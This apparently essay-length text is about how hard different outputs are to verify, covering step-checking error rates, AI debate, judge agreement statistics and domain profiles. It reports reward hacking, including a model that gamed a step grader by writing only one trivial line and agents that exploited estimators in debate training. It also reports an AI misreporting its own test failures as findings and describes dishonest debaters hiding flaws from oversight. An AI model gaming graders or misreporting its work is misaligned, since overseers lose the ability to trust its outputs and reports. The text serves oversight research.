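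An essay's coherence can't be checked by judging each part separately. A sentence about bread prices in 1789 may be strong evidence or irrelevant, depending on the argument around it. Comparing the paragraphs two at a time, which takes 190 comparisons for a 20-paragraph essay, would expose contradictions between pairs, but an essay without such contradictions may still never reach its conclusion. Other checks on the same essay can be split into independent steps, such as checking whether its quotations are accurate.

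### A correct argument with 200 steps

Suppose a checker examines an argument one step at a time and accepts it only if every step passes. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently, it accepts a correct 200-step argument with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To accept 95% of correct 200-step arguments, it can wrongly reject at most about one correct step in 3,900.

Splitting a check into steps damages soundness much less than completeness. If exactly one step is bad and the checker catches 90% of bad steps, it catches this one 90% of the time, whether the argument has two steps or 200. With three bad steps, it catches at least one 99.9% of the time. A 200-step argument also produces about two false alarms on average, which make the real catches harder to use because somebody has to work out which flags are real.

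Repeating the whole check and taking the majority verdict would make things worse here, since a correct argument fails most runs. Rechecking only the flagged steps works better. If a step fails only when two independent checks both reject it, the checker wrongly rejects one correct step in 10,000, and 98% of correct 200-step arguments pass. However, it then catches a single bad step only 81% of the time, down from 90%.

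### Checking a sample of the steps

If one of the 200 steps is bad, checking 10 at random finds it only 5% of the time, even if the checker never makes a mistake. To find it 95% of the time, the checker would have to examine 190 steps. If 20 steps were bad, a sample of 10 would include at least one of them 66% of the time.

Spot checks are useful when a few errors don't matter much. An auditor can get a fair idea of whether false expense claims are common by checking ten receipts. Checking ten steps of a proof reveals little about whether the proof is correct, because one error in the remaining steps would ruin it.

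Spot checks can also deter people from cheating. Someone who gains $1,000 from a false entry and has a 5% chance of getting caught will lose money on average if the fine is more than $19,000. But a fine doesn't prevent honest mistakes or deter a producer that has no reason to care about fines.

### Making one error show up in many places

The *PCP theorem* (short for probabilistically checkable proofs), proved in 1992, states that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. Repeating the check with new random symbols makes the chance of error as small as the checker likes.

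The rewriting spreads each error over most of the text. Suppose each of the 200 steps is assigned a number, which is zero if the step is right and nonzero if it is wrong. Exactly one polynomial of degree 199 or less passes through all 200 numbers. It is zero everywhere if every step is right, but at no more than 199 points if any step is wrong. The producer writes out the polynomial's values at a million points. If a step is wrong, a reader who checks one of these values at random will find it nonzero over 99.9% of the time. Checking one random step of the original argument would find a single wrong step 0.5% of the time.

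A dishonest producer could write down a million zeros, so the full construction also encodes the proof and adds random tests of whether the tables come from polynomials and agree with each other.

All this requires rules exact enough to turn into equations. Lean's rules are exact enough, but no equation determines whether a paragraph belongs in an essay, so that check can't be encoded. The producer also has to rewrite the proof, which makes it longer and unreadable to people. As with a Lean proof, someone still has to read the theorem's statement.

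### Flaws that nobody can find

AI safety researchers have looked for a way to check long arguments that have no such encoding. In *debate*, proposed in 2018, one AI system defends a claim by splitting it into parts, and a second system picks a part to dispute. They repeat this on each disputed part until one is small enough for a human to judge. The human judges only that part, but the method works only if the second system can find the flaw.

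Christiano's proposal to have AI systems search for flaws also depends on whether a check can be split into independent steps. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses the term *obfuscated arguments* for arguments whose flaws neither side in a debate can find.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows it has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims it has none, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges, and says of each that it contains no factor. One of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The opponent therefore has to guess which range to challenge, and the debater splits that range in the same way. After 20 splits, the opponent has about a one in a million chance of having guessed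 right every time.

The argument meets all three conditions for decomposability, but it has too many final parts to check. Each part is small, anyone can check one without the others, and the conclusion follows if they are all true.

A judge could distrust any long argument that might hide a flaw, but would then reject honest ones too. The proof that the quick test works also has many steps, and a dishonest opponent can claim that one of them must be wrong without saying which. Sampling steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step in the honest argument is right and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

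Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to see through the factoring example. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, in which they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, and argues that this claim supports the answer. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten are true, but the debater doesn't know which are false.

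The honest physics arguments were also fragile. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless it has many flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

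*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the second system doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, splits the claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors and inconsistencies, and a human settles the last part directly.

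Suppose an argument has 100 parts and exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being true and still labels the conclusion false. If the prover challenges one of these probabilities as too low, it wins 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Challenging the probability as too high also averages zero, so the prover can't expect to gain points from the flaw without locating it.

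But a dishonest estimator can give the same answers when all 100 parts are true. The honest prover then wins only 0.01 points, although the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the chance that these errors change the conclusion must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is fairly small. For an argument whose 100 parts must all be true, *ρ* is 100.

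An argument from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. So *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are.

The method needs stability only to accept true claims. Without it, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, so the method errs towards rejecting good arguments, much like the checker of 200 steps. The method's guarantees also depend on several other assumptions.

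- The honest prover knows the right answer to every part of its argument.
- The estimator can use somewhat more computing than the prover. The bound on its work includes a factor of 2³*q*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split and the whole of 3*q* is the exponent. That is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten, so each split must be small.
- The human verdicts at the end are right.

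The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The main theorem in an early version of the paper had an error, which a revision dated July 2026 fixes with a new definition of stability.

In the online discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving added that the prover and estimator need similar knowledge, because a stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator. Barnes objected that the stability condition rules out any argument whose steps must all be right, including proofs, and that the method doesn't solve the original examples. She thought the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are, and Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest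 on uncertain evidence.

A newer method replaces the probabilities with spot checks. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the second system can object that an argument is too fragile, in which case the first system loses. If the second system doesn't object, it picks a part of the argument at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter most. If the conclusion is false, each part it picks is false with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

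In the drug example, that is a 25% chance. If each study's reliability depends on a similar majority of other evidence, and so on for three levels, the chance of following a false claim through all three levels is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times would then catch a false conclusion at least 99% of the time. With 99 pieces of evidence at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. But if only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, one bad study could overturn the majority, and the second system would have to check all 50 to be sure.

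This version works for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. An argument with 200 steps that must all be right therefore needs on the order of 200 judgements, no fewer than checking every step would take. The PCP theorem avoids this limit because it uses the equations behind the steps as well as the verdicts on them.

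AI systems may not learn to play these games honestly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover-estimator games, and the agents didn't settle on the honest strategies the theory predicts. Some learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, and others ended up playing in ways that conveyed no information. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train, but they base this on a proof rather than an experiment.

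### AI models that grade each step

Developers already use AI models to grade reasoning one step at a time. Many of these graders are *process reward models*, which give each step a score that can serve as a reward in training.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 graders on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Three leading models of the time wrote the solutions, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. The experts marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step itself was valid, so a grader couldn't judge the steps separately, as Lean's kernel can.

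The weaker graders missed most errors because they accepted almost everything. The published scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. For GPT-5, the best grader, the figures were about 94% and 79%. The 200-step calculation assumes a checker that catches most bad steps, so it overstates the soundness of a grader like Llama.

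It may also underestimate completeness. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would accept only about 63% of correct solutions with eight steps, which is roughly the typical length for the two stronger models. But its scores for whole solutions imply that it accepted at least 85% of the correct ones. Its false alarms seem to cluster in certain solutions, so more of the others have none.

Letting a grader reason longer helped more than asking it repeatedly. A small model, gpt-oss-20B, improved from 60 to 71 on a 100-point measure when it reasoned at length, but a majority vote of up to 16 quick attempts scored barely higher than a single quick attempt. All these graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

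The results so far come from models that had not been trained to raise the grader's scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition problems using only the scores of a process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. During training, the scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded about 4%.

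To see what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when they reworded the solutions. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain.

Gupta and Joshi repeat this figure in a general statement about process reward models, but it comes from one small grader. It is also a share of the gain in score, not in accuracy. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it is poor evidence of better mathematics because almost none of the answers were right.

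A larger grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed in a different way. It checks each step for errors and gives a solution the score of its worst step. The model trained with it learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned a perfect score, while accuracy fell to zero. The grader scored that single step correctly, since it contains no mistake, but error-free steps are not sufficient because a solution also has to solve the problem. The same grader had resisted an earlier attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that would raise its scores, so passing that test did not show that it was safe to use for training.

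In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, training on scores from a process reward model, which grades individual steps, cut a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.11% to 31.16%. The researchers avoided this drop by rewarding correct final answers and using the step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed. This method needs an answer key, which a proof or a policy recommendation doesn't have.

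## Agreement between judges as evidence of verifiability

When there is no answer key, researchers often give the same outputs to several judges and count how often they agree. For example, two teachers can mark the same 100 essays.

If every essay has a right mark, disagreement sets a minimum on the judges' errors. Suppose the teachers mark each essay pass or fail and disagree on 26 of the 100. At least one of them is wrong about each of those 26, so together they have made at least 26 mistakes, an average of at least 13 each. Their agreement on the other 74 doesn't limit how many more mistakes they made, because both could be wrong about all of them.

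Agreement between judges is evidence about the eight properties of a check, so it shouldn't be graded as a ninth. Frequent disagreement suggests that the judges make many errors or apply different specifications, and a separate grade for agreement would count these faults twice. It could also reward bias, since judges who share a bias tend to agree. Wei's "objective truth" criterion, based on whether everyone agrees what a good solution is, has this weakness.

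### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Judges sometimes agree by luck. If two teachers each pass 94% of essays at random, they will agree on about 89% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave out their usual share of passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two sets of 100 outputs with the same raw agreement.

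| | Evenly mixed | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say good | 46 | 90 |
| Both judges say bad | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first judge says good | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second judge says good | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the second set, each judge calls 94 outputs good and 6 bad. Chance agreement is therefore 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

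The judges in the second column may be just as accurate as those in the first. Two judges who each misjudge 4% of outputs, independently of each other, will produce almost exactly the first column when half of the outputs are good and the second when 98% are. Kappa therefore depends on the sample as well as the judges. The low kappa is still a useful warning, because when bad outputs are that rare, only about a third of a judge's "bad" verdicts are right, compared with 96% in the evenly mixed set.

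Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who have both judged every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges, allows for missing verdicts and can give larger disagreements more weight. With marks out of ten, it can use squared differences, so that 6 against 7 counts as 1 and 2 against 9 counts as 49. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff suggested relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. These cut-offs are conventions, and a low alpha doesn't show why the judges disagreed.

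### Why judges disagree

Judges can disagree for at least four reasons, and different studies can tell them apart.

| Cause | Study | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless judging | The same judge marks the same outputs again, months later | Judges contradict their own earlier verdicts |
| Different standards | All the judges use one rubric | Each judge was already consistent, and the rubric brings them together |
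| A vague question | The judges discuss what the question means, then vote again | They find they were answering different questions, and the second votes agree |
| No right answer | All three of the above | The disagreement remains |

Suppose a teacher who marks a set of essays twice gives the same verdict 95% of the time, but two teachers agree on only 75% of the essays. If the two teachers had the same standards and were equally careful, they would also agree about 95% of the time. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from something other than the inconsistency in each teacher's own marking.

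A shared rubric can raise agreement without improving the check if it narrows what judges assess. If teachers award marks only for the number of sources cited, they will agree almost perfectly, but the school still won't know which students can weigh evidence.

Discussion helps when one judge has noticed a mistake the others missed, but it can also lead judges to defer to the most confident person. To find out which happened, researchers can split the judges into several groups that discuss the output separately. If each group becomes nearly unanimous but the groups reach opposite verdicts, the discussions probably produced conformity. Having judges vote privately after the discussion also helps.

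Experts often apply different standards. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Social scientists tolerated risky ideas more than life scientists did, so a careful biologist and a careful sociologist could rate the same idea differently. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so two scientists with similar research interests might agree for reasons unrelated to an idea's merits.

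AI judges agreed only weakly with these scientists' ratings. A model that Evans trained on the ratings beat leading models by up to 27% and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. It therefore predicts well which ideas scientists will like, but someone would have to run the experiments to find out which are true.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, compared with the 61% expected if they had accepted the same number at random, which gives a kappa of 0.33.

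The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted list would have changed if the organisers had rerun the process. Consistency barely changed between the two experiments, although submissions grew from under 1,700 to over 9,000.

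The 2021 figures would arise if every committee accepted the best 7% of papers, rejected the worst 33%, and had a 26% chance of accepting each of the remaining 60%. Two committees would then disagree on 23% of papers. Each would accept about 23% of papers and reject about half of those the other accepted. Other patterns also fit the figures, but this one shows that committees could agree completely about the strongest and weakest papers while much of the programme depended on luck.

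Neither experiment separates the causes of disagreement, but a survey of authors at the 2021 conference gives a clue. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-review Decisions?*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about the order of their joint papers about a third of the time, roughly as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions. People usually know their own papers well, so careless reading probably explains little of their disagreement, and different standards are a more likely cause.

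In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up on the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores correlated with citations seven years later for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores vary less.

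### The most that one score can show

Inconsistent scores also limit how well a judge can track quality. Test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with exam scores, treats each score as the average that the whole pool of judges would give the output, plus random error. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in that average. It equals the correlation between the scores of two judges from the pool if their errors are independent and equally large.

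The correlation between one judge's score and the pool's average is the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 gives a correlation of 0.7. The score can't have a higher correlation than that with the output's true quality, because random error carries no information about quality. It reaches 0.7 only if the pool's average correlates perfectly with quality. If the average's correlation with quality is 0.5, the judge's score has a correlation with quality of 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

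Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores was subjective. That implies a reliability of about 0.5, so a single reviewer's score could correlate with a paper's true quality at no more than about 0.71.

Averaging several scores raises the limit. With four judges and a reliability of 0.49 for each judge, the reliability of the average is 4 × 0.49 / (1 + 3 × 0.49), or about 0.79, and the limit rises to 0.89. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges. If every reviewer overrates papers on fashionable topics, the average will overrate them too, however many reviewers there are.

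### Nine AI judges and two votes

Shared errors are a serious problem for panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, a result Gupta and Joshi cite. The judges were language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

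If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the judges are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent votes. Here *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were right about 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. All nine were wrong about 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong about fewer than one. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel only 77.7%.

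The panel's alpha was 0.55, below even Krippendorff's cut-off for tentative conclusions. The judges therefore disagreed too often to count as reliable, but they made such similar mistakes that most of their votes were redundant.

This experiment counts a judge as right when it agrees with most people, so if people split 55 to 45 over a pair, a judge that sides with the 45 is wrong by this measure. Kohli cites earlier work showing that human disagreement about such sentences is systematic and not just noise, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. This weakens the evidence that the judges were mistaken, but each judge's vote still added little to the others'.

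More accurate judges can have even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of items. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8%, so when one judge made a mistake, the other would make it too about 60% of the time.

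Using leading models from different companies didn't make the judges more independent. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same company. Between leading models and small open-weight ones (models anyone can download), it was only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. But choosing judges only for their independence would have made the verdicts slightly worse, because the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel.

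Ignoring shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses and had ten small-model judges vote on each pair. They found a statistically significant preference for one side in 79% of the samples when they treated the votes as 1,000 independent observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation.

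Nobody can calculate the correlation between judges' errors without knowing the right verdict for at least some outputs. Without an answer key, agreement between two judges could come from shared knowledge or a shared mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. This measurement may not cover errors that a producer later learns to trigger in several judges at once.

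### Experts grading professional work

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, has professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The tasks include writing reports and preparing presentations. According to notes from the podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed only 70% of the time on which piece of work was better. If there were no ties and each side won half of the comparisons, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.4.

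This figure doesn't necessarily mean the professionals were poor judges. If two reports are almost equally good, careful graders will often disagree about which is better. As AI work gets closer to human work in quality, agreement in such comparisons may fall even if the graders are as careful as before.

An average also combines easy and hard verdicts. According to the podcast's notes, the AI made a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, in 2.7% of the tasks it lost. Graders would probably agree about those cases far more often than about which of two competent presentations reads better. For a company that mainly wants to avoid such errors, the 70% figure may be too pessimistic.

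The research group Epoch AI instead graded its tasks against a fixed standard, a rubric of what it expects from a human employee. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks based on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had one attempt per task, no human help and roughly the context that a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

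In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric's items. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Graders who judged only how clearly the report was written might all agree that it was good and miss the mistake.

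A rubric helps graders agree, but it reflects one employer's standard. Hong and colleagues faulted a chart by Fable 5.1 for cramming in too much information, but another organisation might have wanted the detail.

A language model that acts as the grader may favour its own work. Its verdicts could then be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

*Self-preference* of this kind is hard to measure without a separate judgement of quality. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a study of older models, had each model score its own and other models' summaries from one to five, then compared the scores. If GPT-4 gave 3.0 to its own summary of an article and 2.0 to Claude 2's, the normalized score for Claude 2's was 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. A normalized score below 0.5 means the model scored its own summary higher, which isn't a bias if that summary was better.

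### Disagreement about questions that have answers

Judges can also disagree about a question that has a definite answer, so disagreement alone does not show that the question is subjective. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. Two configurations of the same program disagreed on 49.9% of a set of answers, although every answer was mathematically identical to the key, as 0.5 is to 1/2.

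Experts may disagree because the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, while most number theorists thought it was true. Their disagreement showed that nobody could yet verify either opinion, but it didn't show how checkable a proof would be. When a proof appeared in November 2026, people could check it with Lean without relying on number theorists' opinions.

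Experts can also agree on the wrong answer before the evidence is available. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that the continents move until evidence from the ocean floor changed their minds in the 1960s. A survey in 1930 would have found considerable agreement on the wrong view, while one taken as opinion was changing would have found much less agreement despite better evidence.

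One way to tell whether a dispute can be settled later or not at all is to ask both sides what observation would settle it. Suppose two economists debating a pension reform disagree about whether the fund will run out of money by 2040. They can agree now on which accounts to check that year. If they also disagree about how much today's workers should give up for today's pensioners, they may not be able to name any observation that would change either's mind. Separating the two questions turns part of the dispute into a forecast that someone can check later.

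Researchers can estimate how reliable agreement is in a particular field by testing experts on questions that have already been settled. They can give experts who don't know the outcomes only the evidence available at the time, then count how often a unanimous panel was right. If it was right 90% of the time, a unanimous answer to a similar open question deserves roughly that much confidence. Similar settled questions are hardest to find in fields where few questions have been settled, such as long-term policy.

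## Eight domains graded on every dimension

A *profile* is the set of grades on all eight dimensions for one kind of output, one checker and one kind of producer. Making one takes five steps.

1. Choose one kind of output and say what people want from it.
2. Write down the specification.
3. Name the best available checker, which here means the one people rely on for the final decision.
4. Say what kind of producer makes the output, and whether it is trying to do the task or only to pass the check.
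5. Grade each dimension from 1 to 5 against fixed anchors, and record how good the evidence is.

A higher grade always means easier to check, so a 5 for cost means that the check is cheap.

| Dimension | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness (bad outputs accepted) | Up to 0.1% | Up to 1% | Up to 10% | Up to a third | More |
| Completeness (good outputs rejected) | Up to 0.1% | Up to 1% | Up to 10% | Up to a third | More |
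| Worst-case soundness | A proof or calculation rules out every trick | No known trick works | Tricks take rare skill or access | A producer that practises often succeeds | Simple tricks work |
| Coverage (outputs meeting the specification that satisfy the people who want them) | At least 99% | At least 90% | At least half | At least a fifth | Fewer |
| Cost of one verdict | Under $1 | Under $100 | Under $10,000 | Under $1 million | More |
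| Delay | Under an hour | Under a week | Under a year | Under ten years | Longer |
| Public verifiability | Anyone with a computer and public records | Anyone after a few weeks' training | Thousands of specialists | A few specialists or insiders | Only the producer or one appointed checker |
| Decomposability | Separate parts settle the whole | Parts plus a quick check of the whole | About half the work splits | A few parts split off | Nothing splits |

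The cut-offs are arbitrary, but stating them lets two graders find out whether they disagree about the facts or about the scale.

### The grades

| Output | Specification | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of a stated theorem | The theorem's statement in Lean | Lean's kernel, as of December 2026 |
| Factors of a large integer | All are prime, and they multiply to the integer | Multiplication and a primality test |
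| Change to production software | It fixes the reported problem and breaks nothing | The project's tests, then a maintainer |
| Next-day rain forecast | The stated chance is correct | A rain gauge |
| Claim that a drug lowers mortality | Fewer patients die within a set time if they take it | One large randomised trial |
| Forecast about 2050 | The stated chance is correct | Looking up what happened |
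| Translated poem | It keeps the meaning, form and tone | A few bilingual readers of poetry |
| Policy recommendation | It meets the aims in the minister's request | A panel of outside experts |

The grades assume that the producer is a competent person or AI system trying to do the task well, except in the worst-case column, where the producer searches for anything that will pass. Grades marked with an asterisk rest on a measurement or a calculation, and the others are judgments. A range means the grade is uncertain. The rain forecast has two rows because one forecast and a thousand forecasts get very different grades.

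| | Soundness | Completeness | Worst case | Coverage | Cost | Delay | Public | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5* | 5* | 5 | 5 |
| Factors | 5* | 5* | 5* | 5 | 5* | 5* | 5 | 5 |
| Software change | 2–3 | 2* | 2 | 3* | 4 | 3–4 | 3 | 3 |
| One rain forecast | 1* | 2* | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4* | 5 | – |
| 1,000 rain forecasts | 5* | 3* | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2* | 5 | 4 |
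| Drug claim | 3* | 2* | 3 | 3 | 1* | 2* | 2 | 3 |
| Forecast about 2050 | 1* | 2* | 1 | 2–3 | 5 | 1* | 5 | – |
| Translated poem | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Policy recommendation | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |

Only 22 of the 70 grades have an asterisk, and none of those is for the poem or the policy recommendation. Another grader could reasonably set many of the other 48 a point higher or lower.

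### Factors, proofs and code

The prime factors grade higher than the Lean proof because a request for a number's prime factors is almost impossible to misstate, while a Lean theorem can leave out a condition. The check is also hard to fool. A standard primality test makes random choices, and each round passes a number that isn't prime at most a quarter of the time, whatever number the producer picks. After 20 rounds, the chance of a wrong pass is below one in a trillion.

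Lean gets a 5 for completeness because the output being graded is a proof already written in Lean, and the kernel accepts any valid one that the computer has the time and memory to check. If the output were an ordinary proof from a mathematics journal, which Lean can't accept, the grade would be 1. The 5 for soundness is based on the kernel's record with proofs written in good faith, not on a measured error rate.

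Software gets a 2 for completeness because METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had already merged. If all of those changes were good, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32%, barely within the limit for a 2. The grade may be harsh, because the maintainers rated these changes as 90% of the way to being ready to merge on average, and a rejection meant asking for revisions, which a programmer can often make quickly. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally see.

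The grade for soundness is a guess. METR used the maintainers' verdicts as its standard, so its study couldn't count bad changes that passed the tests and were approved by a maintainer.

### One rain forecast and a thousand

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been correct. A checker that accepts the forecast only when it rains will reject 30% of correct 70% forecasts. It will also accept 60% of the 70% forecasts made for days when the true chance was 60%. Measuring rainfall more accurately wouldn't reduce these errors, because each forecast can be checked against only one outcome.

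A thousand such forecasts are much easier to check. If the true chance is 70% each time and the days are independent, the number of wet days will be between 670 and 730 about 96% of the time. A checker that accepts only counts in that range rejects about 4% of correct forecasters. If the true chance is 60%, the probability of at least 670 wet days is less than one in 200,000. But if it is 65%, a count in the accepted range still occurs about 10% of the time, so the 5 for soundness applies only to errors of around ten percentage points or more.

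Forecasters give different probabilities on different days, so meteorologists need a score that can combine them. The usual one, proposed by Glenn Brier in 1950, is

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If it rains on 700 of the 1,000 days, the average is (700 × 0.09 + 300 × 0.49) / 1,000 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 90% on the same days would average (700 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.81) / 1,000 = 0.25, which is worse.

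If the true chance is *p*, the score averages *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score like this *proper* because forecasters do best on average by giving their honest estimate. A thousand rain forecasts get a 4 for worst-case soundness because even a forecaster who knows how the score works can't expect to improve it by exaggerating. A forecaster who could choose which towns to forecast, though, might pick the easy ones.

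The score is also worse for forecasts that match the true frequency but don't distinguish one day from another. If it rains on 300 of 1,000 days, someone who says 30% every day scores 0.21. A better forecaster might say 90% on 250 days, of which 225 are wet, and 10% on the other 750, of which 75 are wet. These probabilities also match the frequencies, but they score 0.09.

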